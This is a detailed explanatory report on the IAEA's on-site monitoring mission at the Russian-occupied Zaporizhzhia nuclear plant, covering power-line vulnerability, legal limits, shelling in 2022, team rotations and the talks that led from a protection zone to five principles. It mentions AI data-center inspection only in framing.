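# The IAEA's Five Principles and On-Site Monitors at the Occupied Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant, and Whether Such Monitors Could Protect AI Data Centers

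## The plant, the IAEA and the rules in force before the monitors arrived

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, in the town of Enerhodar in southeastern Ukraine, is the largest in Europe. Russian forces seized it on 4 March 2022, in the second week of the full-scale invasion, and have held it since. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material and advises states on nuclear safety, has kept a team of unarmed experts there since September 2022. In May 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, gave them the added job of monitoring whether both armies followed five principles for protecting the plant. Whether such monitors can make a site safer in wartime also matters for proposals to station international inspectors at AI data centers.

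### Six reactors and two chains of command

The plant has six Soviet-designed pressurized-water reactors. Each can generate 950 megawatts of electricity, for a total of 5.7 gigawatts, and in 2020 they supplied more than a fifth of Ukraine's power. They stand on the southern side of the Dnieper, beside what was then the Kakhovka Reservoir, which supplied their cooling water. Spent fuel stays in pools inside the reactor containments for up to five years and then goes into casks elsewhere on the site. Much of the plant's trouble since 2022 has involved its power lines. Four 750-kilovolt lines connected it to the Ukrainian grid, and a smaller backup line ran to the coal-fired power station next door.

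The battle for the site lasted about two hours on the night of 3 to 4 March. It started a fire in a training building and damaged a laboratory, an office building and one reactor's transformer, but released no radiation. World Nuclear News' *In quotes* (2022) noted that no military force had occupied a nuclear power plant before, although Russia had taken the disused plant at Chornobyl on the first day of the invasion.

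The Ukrainian staff stayed at their posts under a Russian commander, because Russia had nobody else who could run the reactors. Within days Ukraine told the IAEA that plant managers needed the commander's approval for any action, including technical operation of the reactors, according to Global Issues' *Russian military control of Ukraine nuclear plants cause for grave concern* (2022). Specialists from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, arrived soon after. By late April a group of them wanted daily reports on "confidential issues", including fuel, maintenance and access control. Soldiers took over guarding the site, although Ukrainian law still made the plant's management responsible for it.

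The fullest account of these arrangements is the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), which Grossi published just after his first visit. Plant managers told his team that they had 907 people for emergency duties instead of the usual 1,230, and 80 firefighters instead of 150. Staff needed military permission to reach the cooling ponds, so in an accident engineers might have had to ask soldiers who didn't know how to respond. SpaceWar reported that Russia later barred Ukrainian employees who refused Russian nationality or Russian contracts.

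### Why a shut-down reactor needs electricity

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments left behind keep heating the fuel as they decay, and no one can switch this decay heat off. La Radioactivité's *The embers of fission*, a French physics explainer, puts decay heat at 7 percent of the reactor's operating power one second after shutdown and about 1.5 percent an hour later, after which it declines ever more slowly. A Zaporizhzhia reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so those shares come to about 210 and 45 megawatts. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) writes that decay heat falls below 1 percent, or 30 megawatts for a reactor this size, within a day.

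Pumps have to circulate water to carry that heat away. If they stop for long enough, the fuel heats past its melting point and may release radioactive material, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The spent fuel pools also need pumps. According to USC News' *Cold shutdown reduces risk of disaster at Ukraine nuclear plant*, there are six "huge" pools inside the containments.

The pumps normally run on electricity from the outside grid, which engineers call off-site power. A running reactor can also supply its own plant for a while, but Zaporizhzhia lost that fallback when its operators shut down the last reactor in September 2022. If every line fails, the plant's 20 emergency diesel generators start. Each normally has fuel for ten days, and the first IAEA team heard that the site held 2,250 tonnes of diesel. New fuel has to come by road through a war zone. These generators are in practice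 the last defense, because the plant has little else beyond some mobile pumps and one mobile generator per reactor, which takes about an hour to connect.

The longer a reactor has been off, the less heat its fuel gives off and the longer operators have to restore cooling if it fails. The last of the six units went into cold shutdown in April 2024, which the IAEA says adds several days of margin if cooling stops. That margin has since grown. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) that by 1 September 2026 the plant had been on diesel power for more than 11 days. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, wrote in *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026) that the generators had enough diesel for about ten more days, and that after it ran out, several weeks would pass before the fuel in the reactors could be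 damaged.

When a power line to Zaporizhzhia is cut, someone has to repair it, usually within range of both armies, before the backup generators run out of diesel and the plant risks a meltdown. In November 2026 the plant fell back on its generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

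### What the IAEA may do, and who lets it in

The IAEA has binding legal rights only in safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under its safeguards agreement with Ukraine, which is a treaty, inspectors must take a physical inventory at each power reactor about once a year, and never more than fourteen months apart. They must also check the core after every refuelling, before the operators close the vessel. Cameras and seals can do only part of this work remotely. By mid-July 2022, two refuelled reactors at Zaporizhzhia were still open because inspectors could not get in to carry out overdue checks.

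The IAEA's role in nuclear safety is advisory. It writes standards and sends reviewers to states that ask for them, but it says that the prime responsibility for safety rests with the operator and that regulation is a national matter. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), states have wanted this arrangement because they think a binding global minimum might be hard to raise later and an international regulator would blur the responsibility of the state that has jurisdiction. The agency's statute gives it no mandate for nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, and neither the safety nor the security rules were drafted with an occupying army in mind.

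The agency has no troops and cannot fine or sanction anyone. Its Board of Governors can pass resolutions, and on 3 March 2022 it passed one that "deplores" Russia's actions in Ukraine. The Board can also take a matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. When Grossi offered on 4 March to travel to Ukraine, he said his responsibility was "limited to the safety and security of nuclear facilities" and that he was not attempting a political settlement (IAEA, 2022).

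Legally, Ukraine's consent is the one that counts, because both the plant and the safeguards agreement are Ukrainian. Grossi relied on this in June 2022 when he told the Board that the Ukrainian government "at the highest levels" had requested a mission and that the agreement obliged both Ukraine and the agency to carry it out (IAEA, 2022). Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that owns the plant, replied that nobody from Ukraine had invited the mission and that a visit would "legitimise the occupation", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia mission ‘an obligation’ for Ukraine and IAEA*. Ukraine's nuclear regulator called a mission unacceptable until the Russians had left. Grossi described a deadlock in which both countries wanted inspectors to come, but neither wanted them to come under the other's authority.

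Kyiv has since accepted the mission but still claims control over it. In March 2025 its energy minister wrote to Grossi that the agency could replace its experts only with Ukraine's approval and along routes through Ukrainian-held territory, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Rotation of IAEA Experts at ZNPP Should Take Place* (2025).

Russia's consent has no such legal basis, but the agency needs it because Russian soldiers control access to the plant. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2024) argues that this dependence, together with the agency's need for support from its 178 member states, including Russia, limits its ability to criticize either side or run investigations that would implicate one. The article is critical of the agency, but its argument is hard to dispute, because either government can make the monitors' work impossible and the agency has to plan around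 that.

### The seven pillars

Grossi presented his first set of wartime conditions to the Board on 2 March 2022, two days before the plant fell. The IAEA calls them the seven indispensable pillars of nuclear safety and security. In plain words:

1. Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. All safety and security systems work at all times.
3. Operating staff can do their duties and make decisions free of undue pressure.
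4. Every site has secure off-site power from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency preparations work, on the site and around it.
7. The site has reliable communications with the regulator and others.

The agency took the pillars from its existing safety standards and security guidance, and stated in its September 2022 report that they add no requirements. They worked well as a checklist for judging how bad conditions had become. The G7 "strongly" endorsed them, and Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that his country was strictly complying with them.

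Russia could say so while its army ran the plant, which points to the weakness of the list. The pillars describe a safe plant but don't specify what soldiers must not do or which party must refrain. When shelling cuts a power line, the fourth pillar is no longer met, but each army can blame the other and still profess respect for all seven. Grossi's five principles of May 2023 were an attempt to set rules for conduct.

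### Article 56 and its exceptions

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions did set a rule for conduct in war. The protocol was adopted in 1977 and binds both Russia and Ukraine, and the article gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations. *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022), by two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how the rule works.

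Article 56 forbids an army to attack a nuclear power plant, even one that has become a military target, if the attack may release radiation and so cause severe losses among civilians. The ordinary law of war lets a commander weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, but Article 56 does not. Because the ban applies even when such a release is only possible, the attacker has to establish that it cannot happen. The same protection covers military targets at or near the plant, since a shell aimed at a truck can hit a fuel store.

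The protection lapses if the plant supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou read this narrowly, so that neither supplying a grid the army also uses nor powering an arms factory counts as direct support. Zaporizhzhia has sent no power to any grid since September 2022, so this exception hardly applies to it now. The parallel exception for military targets near a plant is harder to rule out, because guns that fire regularly from beside the reactors might meet the test. Even then, the attacker must respect proportionality and take every practical precaution against a release, and Zeith and Giorgou find it difficult to imagine a lawful strike that spreads contamination.

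The side that holds a plant must also "endeavor" to keep troops and weapons away from it. The article makes an exception for forces whose sole purpose is to defend the plant, and these may carry only the arms that defense requires. Russia has always described its garrison as such a force. The article doesn't provide for inspectors to check whether, for example, a truck in a turbine hall is there to defend the plant.

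The article fits the danger at Zaporizhzhia imperfectly in another way. If a plant were powering an army, Zeith and Giorgou suggest, the attacker might cut parts of the distribution network and spare the plant, though they add that this is "not without risk". For a shut-down plant, losing those connections is the main danger, because the lines that once carried power out now bring in power for the pumps. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the article's core rule also does not cover nuclear facilities other than generating stations. ICRC's *How humanitarian law applies to armed conflict and nuclear power plants* points out that warring parties may fill such gaps, for instance with a demilitarized zone, if they agree to do so.

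### The shelling of July and August 2022

By July 2022 the plant was a military position. In July and August, Ukraine told the IAEA that Russian military equipment was in the turbine halls of Units 1 and 2, and by 24 August Ukraine's regulator had counted more than 40 pieces on the site. Ukrainian drones hit Russian tents and a rocket launcher there on 19 and 20 July, and Ukraine's defense ministry said three Russians had been killed. Neither side took responsibility for the attacks that followed in August.

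On 5 August explosions near the switchboard of a 750-kilovolt line shut down three transformers. One reactor tripped and its diesel generators started. Shells also set fire to the plant's nitrogen-oxygen station that day. The next attack damaged the spent fuel storage area, injured a worker and cut radiation sensor cables. The IAEA's report dates this damage to 6 August in its main text and 7 August in its chronology, a small sign of how much the agency relied on others' accounts. Shelling damaged the fire station on 11 August, and between 20 and 22 August it hit the walkways that staff use to reach the reactors.

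The worst day was 25 August, when the plant lost its last working 750-kilovolt line at least twice and both running reactors tripped. Staff later told the IAEA that 17 diesel generators had started. Over the next two days, shells hit buildings about 100 meters from the reactors, and the site's radiation monitoring was down for about 24 hours.

Russia had meanwhile called a Security Council meeting for 11 August, the Council's second on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear sites, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). The United Nations' *Situation at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant ‘Very Alarming’* gives a full account. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Ukrainian heavy artillery had shelled the plant during a shift change on 5 August to frighten the staff, and that cluster munitions had followed a day later. He argued that it defied logic for Russia to shell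 a plant it held. His Ukrainian counterpart, Sergiy Kyslytsya, accused Russia of "staged shelling", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *In quotes*, and said that only a Russian withdrawal would remove the danger. Western members blamed the occupation itself and did not try to settle who had fired. Russia asked for another meeting on 23 August. *Russia urgently convenes the UN Security Council*, from the Ukrainian outlet Babel, attributes to Russian troops the attacks that Russia blamed on Ukraine. Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that the two sides were still trading such accusations in November 2026.

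Grossi could not say who was right. He told the Council that the reports he was getting from both governments often contradicted each other. Without people at the plant, his agency could not corroborate "some very important facts". He wanted experts there to assess the damage, test the safety systems and see how the operators were working. He also expected their presence to be a "stabilizing influence", according to the IAEA's *Hostilities at Zaporizhzya NPP Must Stop* (2022).

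By the end of the meeting he could tell the members that they all supported a mission, though they did not all want the same one. Nebenzia complained of Ukrainian shelling and said that no mission could go while it continued. Kyslytsya asked for the team to include military experts who could document what the Russian army was doing inside the plant. Grossi was proposing to send nuclear engineers and safeguards inspectors.

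## How the monitors got into the plant and how the mission works, 2022 to 2023

### The argument over the road

By mid-August 2022 Russia and Ukraine both said they wanted inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia plant, but they disagreed about the route. The plant is in Enerhodar, on the Russian-held side of the front. A team could drive from the Ukrainian-held city of Zaporizhzhia and cross the front line, or it could travel through Russia and occupied territory. Kyiv would accept only the first route, because a delegation arriving from Russia would be entering Ukraine without Ukraine's permission.

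In June, Energoatom had opposed any visit, writing that Grossi was trying to reach the plant "by any means" and would "essentially condone all [the Russians'] actions", according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Nuclear Company Critical Of IAEA Plan On Visit To Russian-Occupied Plant*. Espreso's *Russia is preparing for IAEA Director General to visit Zaporizhzhya* (2022) reports the company's argument that inspectors would record a safe radiation background and find the nuclear material under control, which would legitimize the occupation in the eyes of the world. Like the regulator, the company wanted no visit until Ukraine had the plant back, as hromadske's *IAEA Director General wants to visit Zaporizhzhya NPP* reported. The worry was reasonable, because an inspection that finds a plant in good order helps whoever is running it, whatever the inspectors think of how they took control.

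Russia had noticed this too. In early August Yevhen Balytskyi, an occupation official, invited the agency to see how Russian troops were guarding the plant while Ukraine attacked it. Moscow wanted the team to travel through Russia. After the shelling of 5 and 6 August, Ukraine's delegation at the Security Council supported a visit, provided the inspectors came through Ukrainian-held territory.

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Vladimir Putin settled the mission's route in a phone call on 19 August. Putin accepted a French and Ukrainian demand that the team stay out of Russian-occupied territory on its way to the plant, according to a source at the Élysée, the French president's office, cited in *Putin agrees to UN watchdog mission to access Zaporizhzhia plant* (Ataman and Pavlova, 2022). SpaceWar reported that the Élysée also announced that Putin had dropped his demand for the Russian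 route and that the team could come through Ukraine "in respect of Ukrainian sovereignty". In its statement, Russia promised the inspectors "the necessary assistance". Technical talks followed, and the team left Vienna ten days after the call.

### Crossing the front on 1 September

Grossi led the mission himself. When he set off on 29 August, the IAEA said the team would assess the damage, determine whether the main and backup safety systems worked, examine the control-room staff's working conditions and carry out the overdue safeguards checks. He met Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, on the way.

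On 1 September the team drove out of Zaporizhzhia city in white armored Land Cruisers and waited at the first checkpoint because of reported shelling. Enerhodar had been under heavy fire for days. Russia said 60 Ukrainian soldiers had crossed the Dnieper at 6 a.m. that day to seize the plant. Energoatom said Russian shelling had forced one of the two running reactors to shut down. Grossi said he knew about the "increased military activity in the area" but continued, and the convoy reached the plant at about 1 p.m.

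Afterwards he told reporters that his experts were "here to stay", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA 'to maintain presence at Zaporizhzhia'*. He also said that the plant's physical integrity had been "violated several times", and that he could not tell whether this was deliberate. Six experts stayed behind when he left. On 3 September the team moved down to the ground floor of the administration building because of shelling nearby. Four of the six left on 5 September as planned, and the other two stayed as the IAEA's permanent presence at the plant.

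Zelenskyy criticized the IAEA for not yet calling for the plant's demilitarization, and Energoatom complained that the Russians had manipulated the inspectors and lied to them.

### What the team found

The IAEA published the findings on 6 September. The best of them were firsthand observations that replaced other people's claims. The team saw and photographed several Russian military trucks on the ground floor of the turbine halls of Units 1 and 2, as Ukraine had reported, and saw more vehicles under the overpass that connects the reactors. It did not give a total to compare with the Ukrainian regulator's count of more than 40 pieces of equipment. Russia denied using the plant as a shield and said its troops were there to guard it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Power cut after blasts near Ukraine nuclear plant, IAEA report awaited* (2022).

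The team also confirmed the damage, some of it close to the reactor buildings. Shells had hit a tank of turbine oil and the roof of the building that holds fresh fuel and solid radioactive waste. They had also damaged the building with the central alarm station and a container of radiation monitoring equipment beside the spent fuel casks. In the switchyard, where the power lines come in, shelling had destroyed transformers and connectors for two of the four 750-kilovolt lines. Some repairs needed custom-made parts and would take a long time.

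Much of the rest came from interviews with the plant's Ukrainian managers. They said that all safety systems were working normally, and the team was able to check this for one reactor, Unit 6, from its control room. They said that 40 percent of the jobs in physical protection, the plant's own security force, were vacant, while the radiation safety department had 93 percent of its normal staff. They said that the plant's senior managers still made the operating decisions, and that the visiting specialists from Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom unit that runs Russia's nuclear plants, were there to give advice. Ukraine had counted at least 11 Rosatom representatives on the site in March. The agency judged that such people could interfere with the normal chain of command. The managers were answering at a site under Russian military control, so readers of the report could not know how freely they had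 talked.

Perhaps the most worrying finding was that the plant was poorly prepared for an emergency. The Russian military had taken over its emergency center, and the replacement the team visited had no independent power supply or ventilation and no internet connection. Shell damage had forced the plant's fire brigade to move into Enerhodar, so it had to drive farther to any fire. The plant's managers had no contact with the local occupation government, so in an accident they could not have advised it on protecting the public. Ukraine's regulator had suspended inspections on the site in April, which left the two IAEA experts as the only outside inspectors there.

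The agency made seven recommendations, one for each pillar, but had no means of enforcing them. The first was an end to the shelling, which the agency thought would require an agreed protection zone around the plant. It also asked for the removal of vehicles that could interfere with safety systems, clear lines of authority for the operator, restoration of the power lines and safe supply routes.

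### The people and their working week

The team grew from two experts to four by autumn 2022, with each team staying for four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Update 123* (2022), though the team that arrived in January 2023 had only three members. In mid-2023, Grossi gave the monitors the additional job of checking whether the five principles were being observed and announced a larger team. According to the IAEA's review of the first two years, teams normally had up to five members and stayed for about five weeks.

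Each team covers nuclear safety, security and safeguards, and its members get briefings and training before they go. The agency sends designated safeguards inspectors when an inventory check is due, and between checks they help with the safety work. The pool of people willing and able to do this is small. Forty-four staff members of 28 nationalities filled the first 22 rotations at Zaporizhzhia, so many must have gone more than once. The IAEA told its Board of Governors that by August 2025, half of the 176 people it had deployed across all the Ukrainian sites had served on at least two missions, and some on more than 12.

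The monitors work mainly by doing walkdowns, in which they inspect one part of the plant on foot and question the staff who run it. In their first two years they did more than 75 walkdowns of the reactor buildings, 75 of the turbine buildings and 125 of the main control rooms. They did about 350 more elsewhere, such as in the switchyards, pumping stations, diesel generators and rooftops, and more than 100 to measure radiation. They work evenings and weekends when they need to.

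An IAEA statement from May 2024 describes a typical week. The monitors watched an emergency drill for a broken pipe feeding one of the cooling ponds and thought the staff handled it well. They visited all six control rooms. In Unit 2 they looked at the steam generators, saw operators switch from one fuel pool pump to another, and noticed oil leaking from a crane. They walked the site looking for heavy weapons and signs of drone launches, and found neither. They heard outgoing artillery and rocket fire some distance away and small-arms fire closer in. Late the week before, an air raid alarm had kept people from moving about outside for 24 hours.

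The monitors must ask the plant for access, and over the years it has kept some areas closed, including parts of the turbine halls. They also don't always talk to staff alone. In May 2024 they could visit the control rooms but were not allowed to speak to the operators. A year later they could often talk to staff, although security personnel sometimes prevented open discussion. These limits matter a lot for the third pillar, which covers undue pressure on staff, because operators under pressure are unlikely to tell a foreign visitor about it in front of a guard.

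### From a walkdown to a public statement

The monitors write technical reports for headquarters in Vienna. The agency compares their findings with the seven pillars and, since May 2023, with the five principles, and publishes the result as a statement by Grossi. It issued more than 150 press releases in the first two years, or about three every two weeks. They can be very detailed, and one mentioned the leaking crane in Unit 2.

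About every three months Grossi also sends the Board a longer report, which the Board sees before the public does. The report dated 1 September 2025, for example, was "for official use only" until the Board met on 11 September and released it. The IAEA shares radiation readings separately, through a database open to the competent authorities of all member states. The occupation broke the automatic link between that database and the measuring stations around the plant, so the monitors have been passing on the stations' data along with their own measurements.

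The agency is careful to distinguish in its reports between what the monitors saw, which they "observed", and what the plant "informed" them of, which rests on the word of managers who now answer to Rosatom. In the summer of 2025, for example, the monitors watched tests of the emergency diesel generators and could confirm that all of them started on time, but they relied on the plant's statement that the site had enough diesel for about 20 days. When they asked about plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid, they were told either that the matter was confidential or that the plant had no information.

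Voluntary contributions from member states, on top of the agency's regular budget, pay for the mission. By August 2025, 26 states and the European Union had offered cash for the agency's assistance to Ukraine, which includes keeping staff at the nuclear sites. The donors include the United States, Japan, China and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. The agency said then that it still needed about €22 million to keep the whole program, including equipment deliveries, at the same level until the end of 2026.

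### Four more sites

In January 2023, at Zelenskyy's request, the agency also stationed teams at Ukraine's other nuclear sites: the working power plants at Rivne, Khmelnytskyi and South Ukraine, and the closed plant at Chornobyl. Each of these teams has up to three members, who rotate every three to four weeks. In summer 2025 the IAEA had up to 14 staff across the five sites.

The other four sites are a useful comparison because they are all in territory that Ukraine controls. Their teams sometimes have to take shelter during air raid alarms, but they can come and go without asking Russia. In the summer of 2025, all of their rotations went as planned, while those at Zaporizhzhia ran late because military activity put the staff at risk.

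### Getting the monitors in and out

Under the arrangement of August 2022, each rotation required a local ceasefire between the Ukrainian and Russian armies on the line of contact. Oleksandr Savenko, a Ukrainian officer, said in UNN's *Another rotation of the IAEA mission took place* that his army had to secure the ceasefire, clear mines if necessary and see the experts safely across. When Grossi made the trip in June 2023, his delegation walked part of the way because a bridge had been destroyed, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's Grossi 'learned a lot' from Zaporizhzhia visit*.

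The rotation of teams first broke down in February 2023. The mission's three-member fifth team had been at the plant since early January and was due to leave at the start of February. By 21 February, its replacements had been waiting in Ukraine for more than two weeks, and the Russian and Ukrainian governments had issued conflicting statements about why, which Grossi said reflected "their opposing views about the situation", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi's appeal over delay to IAEA staff rotation at Zaporizhzhia* (2023). The team at Chornobyl had changed over without trouble the weekend before.

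The new team got through at the beginning of March, and the three experts it replaced went home a month late. In the IAEA's *Update 149* (2023), Grossi blamed the deadlock on increased fighting in the region and said its end was of major importance for the mission's future. Withdrawing the experts without replacing them would have ended the continuous presence, and he would have had to negotiate the monitors' return. The experts therefore had to stay until both armies were ready to let them out.

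Military activity disrupted the rotations again two years later, and this time the agency gave up the Ukrainian route. In December 2024 a drone hit an IAEA vehicle during a rotation. On 12 February 2025 the agency called off the next rotation partway through, although both sides had given assurances that it would be safe. Russia's defense ministry blamed Ukraine and released a video that appeared to show an explosion beside a road near a convoy. Ukraine blamed Russia and said the aim was to "force the IAEA to violate Ukraine's sovereignty" by making it take another route, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA staff rotation at Zaporizhzhia cancelled due to military activity*.

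On 1 March a new team reached the plant through Russian-held territory for the first time. The day before, a journalist had reported that the agency was planning this, probably through Crimea and despite EU warnings, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *IAEA conducts rotation at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant without Ukraine's approval* (2025). Rosatom said talks about the trip had lasted throughout February and included a meeting with Grossi in Moscow, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine files formal protest over unauthorized IAEA staff rotation at Zaporizhzhia NPP*.

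Ukraine sent the agency a note of protest but held Russia fully responsible. Its foreign ministry said Russia had refused to give security guarantees for the route through Ukrainian-controlled territory (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry*, 2025). The ministry also said Russia had in effect kept the previous team at the plant for 80 days, and that Ukraine had repeatedly offered a safe and legal way out (Ukrinform, *IAEA rotatation at ZNPP done via Russian-controlled territory for security reasons*). Grossi answered that he could not "take risks with the lives" of his experts and that the new route was an exception (World Nuclear News, *Grossi*).

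It's hard to blame him for getting his people out. But whoever was behind the February explosion, Russia got the route it had asked for in August 2022, and what began as an exception was used again. In September 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, announced that the next team would come through Russia for the team's safety, as earlier teams had, according to *На Запорожской АЭС готовятся к новой ротации инспекторов МАГАТЭ*, a report by the Russian military's television channel, Звезда. Rotations on this route don't need a truce on the front line, but they need Russia's permission for the whole journey.

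Rotations have also become less frequent. The 25th team arrived in early November 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 258* (2024), so there had been a new team about every five weeks since the mission began. The 37th team, of four specialists, started work on 20 November 2026, according to Карпенко (2026), in *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti. That is 12 new teams in two years, or one about every two months. The previous team, also of four, had started on 18 September, according to РИА Новости's *На Запорожской АЭС прошла ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (2026), so its tour lasted nine weeks, whereas in 2024 the agency thought five weeks was about right.

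### Did the mission legitimize the occupation?

In March 2025, a reporter asked Grossi whether using the Russian route made the occupation look legitimate, which had been Energoatom's earlier objection. Grossi replied that people had said the same in 2022 and that "we have proven together, Ukraine and the agency, that was not the case". He pointed to the agency's experts at all of Ukraine's nuclear plants and to its work with Kyiv in other areas, including reconstruction, according to World Nuclear News.

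He has a good case on the legal question, because the mission has not led the agency to recognize any Russian claim to the plant. Its Board voted in November 2022 not to recognize Russia's attempt to take ownership, and the agency follows the UN General Assembly resolution that declared Russia's annexation of the region invalid. When the IAEA mentions the plant's links to the Russian grid, or an inspection by the Russian regulator Rostekhnadzor, it adds a footnote referring to the paragraph about that resolution. Kyiv has also changed its mind about the monitors. By Grossi's account, Zelenskyy and his ministers expressed "strong support and appreciation" for the agency's presence at Ukraine's nuclear sites when he visited in June 2025.

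The critics have a better case about appearances. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s IAEA Representative on Grossi’s statement* reports that Grossi told a press conference the March 2025 rotation had gone "exceptionally through Russian territory". Ukraine's envoy to the agency responded that the occupied territories were still Ukrainian. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *IAEA at the Zaporizhzhya NPP*, published on the mission's second anniversary, accused the agency of being on the leash of Russian propaganda. That is too harsh, because the monitors have reported Russian troops and vehicles at the site year after year. Still, Russia uses the visits much as Energoatom predicted. When the 37th team arrived in November 2026, the plant's management announced it on a Russian messaging app, described the plant as part of Rosatom, and said that the Russian defense ministry, national guard and police had kept the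 experts safe, as Карпенко reported.

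## From a protection zone to five principles, September 2022 to May 2023

### A zone with no agreed radius

The IAEA's first plan for the plant was a nuclear safety and security protection zone. Grossi presented it to the Security Council on 6 September 2022, five days after he first crossed the front line, and called it "very simple, but incredibly necessary" (IAEA, *UN Security Council*, 2022). On CNN he described "a shield, a bubble around the perimeter of the facility". Peel (2022), in *Why are the proposals for a demilitarised zone*, took this to mean a demilitarized zone and reported that Zelenskyy had welcomed it.

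Grossi was more careful. When reporters pressed him a week later on whether the zone meant demilitarization, he said it was "basically" a commitment not to aim military action at the plant or at the area around it where an attack could affect its normal operation. AP's *UN nuclear chief pushes for deal on nuke plant safety zone* reports that he was still working out how far that area would extend and what his experts would do inside it. He said both governments were asking "lots of questions". The talks never resolved whether the zone would require the Russian garrison to leave, as demilitarization would have, or only bar attacks on the plant.

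Many governments outside the war supported the plan. The IAEA's Board endorsed Grossi's call in mid-September. On 21 September, at a meeting Macron hosted in New York, nine countries including Ukraine backed Grossi's proposals, and Grossi said he was "increasingly confident" that the zone would exist "very soon", according to the IAEA. He met the Russian and Ukrainian foreign ministers that week, then Zelenskyy in Kyiv on 6 October and Putin in St Petersburg on 11 October.

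In the same weeks, Russia declared the region annexed and put a new Moscow-based company in charge of the plant. Russian forces detained the plant's Ukrainian director, Ihor Murashov. Rosatom demanded that the staff sign new contracts, while Energoatom told them not to. Any agreement about the land around the plant now involved territory that Russia claimed as its own.

By 10 November the IAEA reported "progress" but no agreement. Its description of the zone had narrowed to a ban on any attack, aimed at the plant or launched from it, that might affect nuclear safety and security. The agency also expected its experts to report to Grossi on whether the parties kept any commitments they made.

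### What each side demanded

In early December Grossi told the Italian newspaper La Repubblica that both sides accepted the principle of not shooting at the plant or from it, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The interviewer reminded him that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, also wanted heavy weapons and Russian soldiers removed. Grossi called the Ukrainians' request to remove the weapons understandable and said it would be part of the general agreement.

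Ukraine's demands went further. Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal wanted Ukrainian control restored and the "complete withdrawal" of Russian troops and Rosatom staff, according to Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Presses for Safety Zone in Ukraine*. The head of Energoatom, Petro Kotin, said on 4 January 2023 that a zone wasn't "realistic" and predicted that the Ukrainian army would have to retake the plant. Russia wanted Ukraine to stop shelling, which Ukraine denied doing. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said on 30 January that Moscow was waiting for Kyiv to answer its proposals and that Kyiv was "just stalling".

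Each side had a sound military reason to refuse the other's version of the zone. If both armies stopped firing around the plant without withdrawing, Russia would keep a protected position on the front just as Ukraine was preparing a counteroffensive in the area. If the zone were demilitarized, Russia would lose the plant without a battle. The zone's radius was a further problem because Ukraine held the far bank of the reservoir. A circle much wider than the water would have included land held by both armies, and their generals would have had to agree on which guns to move.

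The generals joined the talks, and Grossi said in January that this was making a deal harder, according to a Reuters report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai. He had hoped to finish by the end of 2022. He told Vatican News (2023) that much of the discussion was now about "territorial, perimeter aspects", which were the militaries' concern. On 9 and 10 February he was in Moscow, where Rosatom head Alexey Likhachev said the talks offered a chance to get "a step closer" to a zone.

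Russia later blamed the failure on Kyiv's unwillingness to promise not to shell the plant. Some evidence suggests that Kyiv was the one holding out. Grossi had discussed presenting a set of principles to the Security Council in February, when Malta held its presidency, but dropped the idea once it was clear that Ukraine did not back them, according to *IAEA chief aims to present Zaporizhzhia deal to UN this month* (Irish and Murphy, 2023), a Reuters report based on diplomats' accounts. But Russia was asking Ukraine to accept limits on fighting for its own plant while Russian troops stayed inside it. A refusal on those terms is understandable and doesn't show that Ukraine wanted to shell reactors.

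### From territory to conduct

In public, Grossi was still calling for a zone on 6 March, when he told the Board that the situation showed an "urgent need" for one, according to Interfax's *IAEA director general says has intensified consultations on ZNPP safety and security*. Three weeks later, on the eve of his second trip to the plant, he said in an interview that the plan might now set out "what people should do, or shouldn't do" to protect it "instead of having a territorial concept", as Malay Mail (2023) reported. At the plant on 29 March, he said that territorial aspects "pose certain problems", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi focusing on 'realistic and viable' plan for Zaporizhzhia*. He wanted proposals that everyone could accept.

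Grossi also changed the parties to the proposed agreement. "They are not agreeing with each other. They are agreeing with the IAEA," he said of the two governments, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA head*. This was clever because neither government would have to sign anything with its enemy, and Ukraine would not have to treat Russia as a party with rights at the plant. Grossi thought a deal was "close". Zelenskyy, asked about it in a separate interview, said "I don't feel it today", according to BreakingNews.ie (2023).

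Grossi went on to Kaliningrad on 5 April to see Likhachev and other Russian officials. By mid-May, diplomats were telling Irish and Murphy that Ukraine now backed the plan but that Russia's position was less clear. Grossi was supposed to have both governments' backing before he went to the Council on 30 May. The next day, Economichna Pravda's *Ukraine and Russia do not approve IAEA protection plan for ZNPP* (2023), citing Reuters, reported that Russia had not agreed to abide by the principles and that Ukraine wanted to add to them.

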